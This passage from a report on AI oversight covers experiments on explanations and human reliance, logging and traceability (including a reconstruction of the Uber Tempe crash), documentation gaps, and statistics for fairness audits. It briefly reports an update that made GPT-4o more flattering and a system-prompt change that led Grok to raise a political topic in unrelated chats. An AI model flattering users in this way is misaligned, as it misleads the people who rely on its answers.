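The researchers then added a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who didn't. If seeing the formula had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. A second experiment with prices a tenth as high gave the same result.

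In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate for every apartment before they saw the model. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice,

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same whether people saw the simple formula or the complicated black box. The harmful effect of the formula also disappeared.

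Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment. So in the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who didn't. With the message, there was no significant difference between the two groups, and people corrected the model more overall. The warning drew attention to the unusual input, which the explanation of the model had not done. A bank could produce such warnings for a black box too, by automatically checking whether an application resembles the ones the model learned from.

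This weakens the case for interpretable models, at least as a safeguard at the moment of decision. The formula was simple and completely faithful, yet seeing it made people worse at catching a large error. It did help the researchers, who read it, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and designed the strange apartments around that flaw. Like auditors, they had time and were looking for a weakness, which usually isn't true of a loan officer with forty applications to process.

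### Fairer decisions or different overrides

Most people are alert to a model that uses gender. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how people respond to such a model. They asked 600 lay people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. One group saw only a model's recommendation. The other two also saw highlighted words that LIME had identified as important.

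One of these groups saw highlighted words from a model that used occupational terms such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", while the other saw highlights from a model that used words linked to gender, such as "husband" and "wife". The two models gave identical recommendations for all 14 biographies, so the groups saw different reasons for the same advice. Eight recommendations were right. In the other six, the models followed stereotypes and mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

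Explanations did not improve accuracy, which was 59.5% without them, 56.9% with explanations featuring occupational words and 58.0% with those featuring gendered words. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Explanations did change how often people overrode the model. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas account, Gallaga reports that the override rate was 4.5 percentage points higher with gendered words than with occupational ones. But the extra overrides applied to correct and incorrect recommendations alike. People who rated the model as least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations and those who rated it as most fair overrode 31%, but the two groups did not differ in how well they chose which ones to override.

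The effect on equality was larger. Without explanations, people mistook 41.3% of female professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of male professors. Explanations with gendered words cut this gap from 19.3 to 9.7 points, because people made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. An auditor who looked only at the gap would record a clear success and miss that people had become more willing to call any woman a professor, including women who were teachers.

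The gap grew when people saw occupational words. These people also rated the procedure as fairer, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 2.5 for those who saw gendered words, even though the recommendations contained exactly the same stereotyped errors in both groups. This is a problem for using explanations as evidence of fairness, because a provider could make a biased system look acceptable, and weaken people's resistance to it, by having it rely on respectable-looking inputs that lead to the same errors.

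### Bias through a proxy

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested such inputs in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 350 online participants to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The model gave biased advice, predicting timely repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. In one version the model used gender itself, and in the other it used the applicant's college, which could indicate gender because some were women's colleges. The explanation was a bar chart of each input's weight, and it was accurate because the model was simple.

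The chart helped people recognise that the model was unfair when it used gender, but not when it used college. In both versions, people who saw the chart accepted fewer women than people who saw only the prediction, so the explanation made decisions less equal even when it helped people recognise the bias. Some participants adopted the model's assessment of the colleges. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college". Accuracy rose, but the researchers had built a link between gender and repayment into the data, so decisions that matched the bias were often counted as correct.

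Halfway through, participants learned that the model accepted women at less than 80% of the rate for men. Some also learned which colleges were mainly for women. One participant was unmoved and wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Without the chart, the information did not change how equal the decisions were. With the chart, it led people to accept more women, and in the college version the decisions became significantly more equal. However, people who had both the chart and the information decided no more equally than people who had neither, so the information seems only to have undone the harm from the chart.

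Even so, people working with the model made somewhat fairer decisions than the model alone in every version, but explanations were not the reason.

A newer paper, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), reports a much better result. Participants saw charts of how biased the model was overall and which inputs contributed to this, so they could see the bias without having to infer it from reasons for one decision. The 48 lay participants decided whether to grant parole under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with AI advice, and with both advice and charts. The gaps in their accuracy between Black and white candidates were smallest with the charts.

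This result could simply reflect the number of cases each person judged, which was 8 alone, 16 with advice and 32 with charts. The 8 cases judged alone included only four Black and four white candidates, so a single extra mistake moves the gap by 25 points, and even a completely unbiased person will usually show a large gap. The last column below gives the average gap expected from someone with a 60% chance of being right about every candidate, roughly the participants' accuracy.

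| Condition | Cases | Average gap found | Average gap from chance alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| AI advice with charts | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Chance alone would produce gaps at least as large as those Daish and colleagues found, and those gaps would shrink in the same way. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of cases would not distort the results, but this calculation suggests otherwise. The charts also showed random numbers rather than a real model's bias, and they had no significant effect on automation bias. Showing people group-level evidence is still a sensible idea, and an experiment with equal numbers of cases could test it properly.

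### Averages over many experiments

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no support, but explanations added little in the comparisons with AI advice alone, which covered 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias in their methods tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations based on similar examples, so providers are unlikely to solve the problem just by switching between them.

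An average effect close to zero can hide cases where explanations help and cases where they do harm. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for a condition that distinguishes the two. They re-analysed 74 studies and compared each human–AI team with whichever of the two did better alone. This standard is demanding because a team fails it whenever the person makes the result worse than a more accurate model's own advice.

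Teams with explanations scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better partner (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48) when participants never learned the right answers. When participants learned the right answer after each case, the estimate was 0.30 standard deviations above the better partner, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. A plausible reason for the difference is that feedback teaches people which kinds of explanations go with mistakes. Without feedback, wrong and right explanations can look equally good throughout the experiment.

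This evidence is only suggestive, because just 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback and none randomly varied it, so those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways. Feedback is also hard to get in high-risk uses. A bank gets it years later and only for the loans it makes, and an employer rarely finds out how a rejected candidate would have performed.

### Cheap checks and other favourable conditions

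Fok and Weld propose instead that an explanation helps when it lets the person verify the answer. Checking the answer with the explanation must also take less effort than solving the problem from scratch, or people won't bother. Suppose a credit-scoring system refuses an applicant and gives an income of €4,000 a year as the reason. A loan officer can look at the payslip, see that the figure should be €40,000 and correct it in a minute. If the reason given is a short credit history, and the history really is short, the officer can confirm that input but can't verify the prediction that the applicant will default.

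Discrimination is usually harder to verify this way than a wrong figure, because the officer sees one applicant at a time. This may be why explanations in Goyal and colleagues' experiment exposed the direct use of gender but not the use of a proxy. To detect discrimination by proxy, the officer would need to know both that the input is a proxy and how the model treats the group as a whole.

In some experiments, explanations have helped people catch errors. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a 2025 study, gave people without medical training a model's predictions about radiology reports. When both the person and the model had been wrong, people moved to the right answer after they saw the model's explanation. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider their own reading. Written reports suit this well because readers can reread the passage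 in question.

*Knowing (Not) to Know*, also from 2025, reports two experiments in which experts could either make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of how the AI generally makes its predictions became better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively. The benefit came from better choices about which cases to delegate, not from checking the AI's answers. An employer could train recruiters on a system's general strengths before they start, but it would still need another way to catch errors in the cases they delegate.

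Training could also help people read explanations. Cinà and colleagues compare explanations with p-values, which many researchers misuse, although nobody takes this as a reason to abandon significance tests. The comparison is partly fair, but when Goyal and colleagues gave participants a short lesson on the model's bias, they did only as well as they would have without explanations.

### Short tasks and few real decisions

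Most participants in this research are paid volunteers who work online for less than an hour. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice. Schoeffer and colleagues paid a bonus of five pence for each right answer. These experiments can't show whether a loan officer who uses the same system for years is more likely to learn how it tends to behave or to stop reading the explanations after a week. Even the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study judged written cases, without a patient to examine or colleagues to consult.

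Errors were also unusually common in these experiments. Schoeffer and colleagues' model was wrong in six of 14 cases, and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study got half of their advice from a biased model. A system in real use may be wrong in only one case out of fifty, and people are probably less alert after approving forty-nine correct outputs in a row. The experiments may therefore make oversight look better than it would be in practice.

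The kinds of explanation tested in these experiments may be out of date. Participants mostly saw highlighted words, saliency maps or bar charts, while many people now get explanations as fluent text from a language model and can ask it further questions. Such text might be easier to check, for instance if it cites a document, but it might also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

A deployer could test whether explanations help its own officers instead of relying on results from other tasks. It could insert files with known errors into their normal work, show explanations to a random half of the officers, and count how many errors each half catches. If officers catch 30% of errors without explanations and 50% with them, a trial with about 90 planted errors in each half would reveal the difference roughly four times out of five. The deployer would need more planted errors if a few officers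 handled most of the files, because their habits would largely determine the result.

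## What logs and technical documentation can establish

The people who supervise a system will miss some of its errors, with or without explanations. Whether anyone can find those errors later depends largely on what the provider and deployer recorded.

### What a traceable system keeps

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gap between general calls for traceability and the detailed logging that organisations would need to achieve it. For hiring software, traceability takes roughly these records:

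| Record | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Data | Where each data set came from, its version and every change anyone made to it |
| Training | The code, settings and data version behind each model |
| Release | The version number, the date, the reason for the change and who approved it |
| Tests | Which version the provider tested, on what data and with what results |
| Each decision | The input, the output, the time, the version of every component and what the recruiter did |

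The AI Act's logging duty is much less specific. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the Act's rules on documentation and record-keeping use the word "traceability" once and never define it. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) notes that providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. If an applicant complains after seven months, the employer may already have lawfully deleted them.

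Logs for systems built on language models need to record the instructions and other material the model was given, as well as the model version. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how xAI's chatbot Grok began raising a South African political topic in unrelated conversations in May 2025 because of a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. A log that recorded only the model version might have shown nothing unusual. Agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps, also read web pages and write to their own memory. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends saving this material in full where it has no version number, because it may no longer exist after an incident.

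### Reconstructing one rejected application

Punzi and colleagues divide AI-assisted recruitment into five stages. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers, scores each applicant against the job and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then decides. Suppose a 52-year-old applies to be a warehouse manager, isn't shortlisted and suspects her age was the reason. With complete records, an investigator could proceed as follows.

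1. **Find her entry in the log.** It holds her CV, the information that the software extracted, her score of 61 and her rank of 41st out of 200. The employer invited the top 30. Version 5.2 of the extraction program read the CV, and version 3.4 of the scoring model scored it.
2. **Compare the CV with the extracted information.** The CV lists 15 years of experience, but the software recorded three. The missing job began in 1998.
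3. **Run the stored CV through the same versions again.** The score is 61 again, so the result is reproducible. If a language model does the scoring and its answers vary, the investigator repeats the run many times to see the range.
4. **Correct the error and rerun.** Her score rises to 78. The same fault may have affected her rivals, so the investigator reruns all 200 applications, and she comes 17th.
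5. **Check what the recruiter did.** The log shows that he confirmed 170 rejections in four minutes and never opened her CV.
6. **Trace the fault to its origin.** The release record shows who approved version 5.2 and when. The test report covers 500 CVs, none of which lists a job that began before 2000.
7. **Find everyone else.** The log lists 14,000 applications at six employers that went through the same two versions. Rerunning each vacancy with a repaired extraction program shows who else should have made a shortlist.

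The last search works only if the log records a version number for every component. If the investigator could search only by scoring model, the results would include applications that an earlier extraction program had read correctly and would miss any that version 5.2 misread for a different scoring model.

Rerunning applications is harder when the provider rents its language model from another company. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, but the model kept its name. To find out which version produced a decision logged only as "GPT-4o", someone has to match the decision's time to the supplier's release history. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, nobody can rerun the decision.

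A legal claim can depend on whether an AI system assessed a particular person. In the US case *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants accuse the software company of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. A court provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective age claim if the software had "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people joined, and that in November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group, saying there was no evidence that its AI had scored them. Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. The judge had earlier ordered Workday to list the customers who had enabled one set of features, according to HR Dive. Such a list identifies employers, but showing whether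 the software scored a particular application requires a record of the individual decision, which a rejected applicant is unlikely to have.

### Proof of what happened

In the warehouse example, the records prove that the software dropped a job from the CV, who approved the faulty version and that the recruiter didn't look. They also make the result reproducible. If the software had instead read the CV correctly and the scoring model had marked the applicant down for a career break, the records would be just as complete, and the investigator would find that everything had worked as intended. But deciding whether employers should accept a rule that penalises career breaks, which women take more often than men, requires a standard and a measurement of the rule's effects.

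*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides compliance checks into controls, which establish accountability and traceability, and tests, which provide evidence of how a system behaves. All four of its checks on record-keeping are controls, as are four of its five checks on technical documentation. The exception is the check on evidence of performance.

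Even the historical claims depend on the log being genuine. Buscemi and colleagues therefore ask for tamper-evident logs. A common method gives each entry a digital fingerprint calculated partly from the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. This reveals later changes, but it can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it or that the software recorded everything relevant.

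Even good records may not reveal the cause of a fault. OpenAI had far better access to GPT-4o's history than any outside investigator would, but Ezell and colleagues note that the cause of the model's flattery wasn't obvious even to the company. OpenAI suspected a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial. Investigators can use a list of changes to form hypotheses, but they then have to test them.

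### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 40 miles per hour, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's logs to reconstruct how the system had classified the woman and where it had predicted she would go.

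| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
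| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the woman's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it tracked her for more than four seconds without detecting that she was walking across the road. When it finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

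The logged speeds show that the delay left the car too little room to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the woman, but stopping within the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake would have taken about 40 metres. When the system first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and needed about 42 to stop, so a correct prediction at that point could still have saved her.

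Records also contradicted what the operator told investigators. She said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. For 34% of the time the car was moving, video from inside it showed her looking down towards the place where she kept her phone, and records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme. The NTSB also compared Uber's data on the car's movements with data from Volvo's recorders, and the two matched. The NTSB therefore didn't rely only on the operator's account or Uber's logs.

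The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The NTSB found the underlying fault in the design, which "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

Uber had good reason to expect this situation. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber also trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. Running the automated system through the same kind of exercise could have exposed the fault before anyone was hurt. But the system might have passed with a dummy that it recognised easily, so the test would have needed someone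 harder to classify, such as a person pushing a bicycle at night.

After the crash, Uber and Volvo used the records to simulate how other systems would have responded. Uber tested its software from September 2018, which recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle other crossings, because Uber ran the simulation itself and had changed the software in response to this crash. Volvo tested the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, on 20 variations of the woman's movements. Assuming perfect sensors, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

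Uber also had records that supervisors could have used to prevent the crash. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked the video of the operator in the crash. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so nobody could calculate what share of the operators it checked had broken the policy.

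### Tying a test to the system in use

A test result applies to the system as it was when tested. Suppose a January report in the hiring provider's file shows that version 3.1 of the scoring model shortlisted women and men at nearly equal rates. By June, employers are using version 3.4 with a new extraction program and a higher cut-off score. The January result may still hold, but finding out requires a new test or a record showing that the changes couldn't have affected it. If the report doesn't name a version, nobody can tell whether it is out of date.

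A record of which CVs were used for training and which for testing also matters, because it is the simplest way to rule out overlap between the two sets. If some CVs are in both, the model has been trained on the right answers to part of the test, and its measured accuracy will probably be too high.

Auditors need traceability to rely on a test result. Without documentation, they can still run a paired test on a hiring system, but the result holds only for the system as it was that day. With version records, investigators can also extend a finding from one system to others running the same version. After finding a design fault in one Uber test car, the NTSB established that all of Uber's test cars of that model were running the same software, so the others had the fault too.

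### How complete documentation is in practice

Public documentation of AI models usually identifies the model but contains little information about how developers built or tested it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A program converted each model's public information into a standard inventory and scored it for completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100, but this overstates how much is documented, because every inventory received 20 points for basic fields such as a serial number. The section covering data, settings, evaluation and limitations was only 19.5% complete on average. About 39% of the models named a data set, 25% gave training settings, 17% described limitations and 10% discussed safety risks. The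 true figures could be somewhat higher, because the program may have missed information written in ordinary prose.

Other counts of what developers document vary with the models sampled. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no model card, the page on which developers describe a model, and that fewer than 15% report accuracy. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 models that do have cards. More than 90% of those cards include evaluation metrics, but only about 60% describe uses for which the model is unsuitable, which an employer choosing a model for hiring would particularly want to know.

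Large developers also disclose little of the information that the provider of a hiring system would need from them. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release. New criteria and newly included companies may explain part of the fall.

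Public summaries of AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration often omit the evidence needed to judge bias. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% of summaries didn't report study participants' demographic characteristics and 91.3% reported no assessment of bias. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported race or ethnicity. Fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for how often the device detected a condition and how often it correctly ruled one out. Manufacturers may have given the regulator more information than the summaries contain.

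None of these figures measures the technical files the AI Act requires. Those files go to authorities rather than the public, and providers of hiring and credit systems don't need them until December 2027. More complete files won't necessarily mean better systems. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared the documentation of 500 models with their measured performance and found only a weak positive correlation.

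## Measuring accuracy and discriminatory outcomes on test data

Tests measure a system's performance on a sample of cases with known answers, but employers, regulators and applicants want to know how it will perform on people it hasn't assessed yet.

### What a sample can support

Suppose a hiring system makes the right recommendation for 80 of 100 test applicants. Another 100 applicants would probably give a slightly different figure. If the testers drew the applicants at random from the people the system will assess, the 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n cases is about

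1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For a measured accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points with 100 test cases and 2.5 points with 1,000. A result of 80% on 100 cases is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 72% to 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

The formula is unusable when a system makes no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. Testers can instead use the rule of three, by which the failure rate is probably below 3/n if n independent trials produce no failures. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 flawless trials support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 1%. Testers need 30,000 flawless trials to claim a rate of at most one failure in 10,000.

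A gap between two groups is less certain than either group's rate, because both rates contain sampling error. In the earlier lending example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men would all have repaid, but the bank refused 30% of the women and 20% of the men. The margin of error on the ten-point gap is 3.8 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Showing that a gap is at most two points, as the bank requires, is much harder. Even if the model refuses exactly 20% of both groups in the long run, the bank needs about 8,400 creditworthy people in each group to have an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval lies within two points of zero. A provider that tests a few hundred people and reports "no significant difference" therefore has little evidence that the gap is small.

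Adding people to the larger group does little to reduce the margin of error on the gap between two groups. With 100 people in one group and 10,000 in the other, the margin is still about 8 points if both groups have a rate of 80%. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) accordingly measures how much data an audit needs by the minimum number of people from each group.

Counting records can also overstate the evidence. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one comparison of true positive rates by race used 43 hospital visits in one group and 31 in the other, but these came from only 38 and 24 patients. Repeat visits by the same patient tend to be similar. Even if all the visits were independent, the margin of error on the gap could be as wide as 23 percentage points.

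The same paper shows that a verdict can be fragile when the margin of error is wide. The researchers ran unchanged models under different numerical set-ups and checked whether they still passed or failed a five-point limit on the gap between groups. Six of the 17 verdicts whose sampling interval included the limit changed, and none of the other 43 did. The researchers divided the verdicts this way only after seeing the results, and many verdicts used the same records, so the contrast is only suggestive. It is still a good reason for a regulator to ask for the interval along with the verdict.

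### Small and combined groups

Equal results for women and men, and for Black and white applicants, don't guarantee equal results for Black women. Consider four groups of the same size:

| | Black | White | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women selected | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Men selected | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Both selected | 40% | 40% | 40% |

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) pointed out that equal selection rates for groups do not imply equal rates for their subsets. An auditor who compares only the group totals can therefore miss differences between subsets, so auditors have good reason to test combinations of characteristics.

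Combined groups quickly become small. If an ethnic minority makes up 4% of a test set of 10,000 people, it has 400 members in the set, including about 200 women and perhaps 30 women over 55. With 30 people, the margin of error on a rate of 80% is 14 percentage points. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for this kind of analysis, uses separate methods to calculate intervals for groups of 50 or fewer, because a standard method works very poorly for them. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups also make 40 combinations. If the auditor tests each one at the usual 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87% even if the system has no disparities.

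*KAISEN* (2026) audited clinical risk models across 78 patient subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 patients in the test data, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. In its simulations, an audit with 500 patients per group detected a true five-point gap in error rates only 9% of the time, and one with 8,000 per group detected it 73% of the time. None of the 78 subgroups had 8,000 patients. Audits need so many patients partly because only those who have the outcome count towards the true positive rate.

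Many audits ignore these margins and compare the measured gap with a fixed limit. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) tested this practice by splitting two standard data sets into training and test data in 20 random ways, training a model each time and measuring gaps in selection rates. For one small group in the data on COMPAS, a US score that predicts reoffending, a fixed limit of ten percentage points signalled unfairness in roughly half of the splits. For one large group in the income data, the limit missed a gap that was clearly larger than chance would explain.

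Ferrara and colleagues replace the limit with a significance test. It uses the ordinary formula when every cell of the comparison has at least 30 people and a Bayesian calculation otherwise. They also calculate when a group is too small for any test to find a disparity. If a system refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused, before the test can find a disparity, because 35 refusals in a row would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time at that rate (0.9³⁵ ≈ 0.025).

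Significance tests have their own weakness, because they can miss a disparity simply because the group is small. In the same setting, a group of 20 people could all be refused without a significant result. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes "certification" audits, which identify groups whose disparities are statistically insignificant. That name could mislead when a group is small, since readers would think the audit had found equal treatment. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating such a group as unresolved and publishing the raw gap, the interval, the group's size and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. The auditor can then collect more data or pool similar groups, although pooling may hide the disparity the auditor was looking for.

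### Selection rates, error rates and precision

The size of a gap between groups depends on what the auditor compares, even if the gap is measured perfectly. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B are qualified. The system selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups, so it selects 450 people from group A (400 qualified and 50 unqualified) and 240 from group B (160 qualified and 80 unqualified).

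| Measure | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants whom the system selects | 45% | 24% |
| True positive rate | Share of qualified applicants whom it selects | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of unqualified applicants whom it selects | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | Share of the people it selects who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The system is fair when judged by its error rates. Qualified people are equally likely to get an interview whichever group they belong to, and the same is true of unqualified people. The system is unfair to group B when judged by its selection rates, since people in group B are about half as likely to get an interview as people in group A. It is also unfair when judged by precision, since a third of the people it selects from group B are unqualified, compared with a ninth of those from group A. A manager who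 notices this may start to distrust every recruit from group B, including the 160 who are qualified.

The four-fifths rule uses only the selection rates. It comes from the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection, which are part of the regulations of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). Federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 24 / 45 = 0.53, so the system fails.

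The rule applies to the ratio of selection rates, although Ferrara and colleagues describe it as a limit of 0.2 on their difference. Selection rates of 10% and 5% differ by only five points, but their ratio is 0.5, which fails. The result also depends on whether one compares approvals or refusals. The bank that refused 30% of creditworthy women and 20% of creditworthy men approved 70% of the women and 80% of the men. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.875, which passes, even though women were refused one and a half times as often.

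A fixed ratio also doesn't account for sample size. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. Hiring 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women passes the rule, although chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Under the guidelines, a gap that fails the rule may not count as adverse impact if it comes from small numbers and isn't statistically significant, and a gap that passes may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". When numbers are too small, agencies may consider results from a longer period or from similar use of the selection procedure elsewhere.

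### Why the measures conflict

The base rate, the share of each group that is qualified, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. This difference makes it hard for the employer to improve the system until it passes every test. The table shows the original system and three alternatives, with group A's figure first in each pair.

| System | Selection rates | Ratio | True positive rates | False positive rates | Precision |
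|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 45%, 24% | 0.53 | 80%, 80% | 10%, 10% | 89%, 67% |
| Equal precision | 45%, 18% | 0.40 | 80%, 80% | 10%, 2.5% | 89%, 89% |
| Meets four-fifths rule | 45%, 36% | 0.80 | 80%, 90% | 10%, 22.5% | 89%, 50% |
| Never wrong | 50%, 20% | 0.40 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

Making precision equal widens the gap in selection rates. Meeting the four-fifths rule by selecting more people from group B lowers that group's precision to 50%. Even a system that makes no mistakes fails the four-fifths rule, because it selects people in proportion to each group's base rate.

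Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the conflict between precision and error rates as an equation. If p is the base rate, then in every group

false positive rate = [ p / (1 − p) ] × [ (1 − precision) / precision ] × true positive rate.

For group A this gives 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 10%, and for group B 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10%. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

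Chouldechova used the result to explain the dispute about COMPAS. ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both statements were correct. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. By her equation, if precision and true positive rates were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. To equalize the false positive rates while keeping precision equal, the company would have had to let the true positive rates differ.

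Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They consider three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 are qualified. The other two require both groups to have the same average score among qualified people and the same average score among unqualified people. A system can meet all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are equal or it predicts perfectly.

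The reason takes a few lines. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x the average score of unqualified people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, and therefore x = [ p / (1 − p) ] × (1 − y).

For group A this means x = 1 − y, and for group B it means x = 0.25 × (1 − y). Both x and y can be the same in the two groups only if y = 1 and x = 0, which requires a system that is always certain and always right. The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so the conflict also affects human recruiters who rate candidates.

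These theorems do not establish which measure matters most. Someone who would not reoffend has an interest in equal false positive rates. A judge who reads the scores needs calibration, because otherwise the same score corresponds to different risks of reoffending in different groups, which gives the judge a reason to treat the groups differently. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

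Providers can also exaggerate the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conditions can all nearly hold when the base rates are nearly equal. If 48% of group B were qualified instead of 20%, the original error rates would give precision of 89% for group A and 88% for group B, and a selection ratio of 0.97. A provider that cites the impossibility results to excuse a large gap should first report the base rates and show that they explain the gap.

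### Measures closest to legal tests

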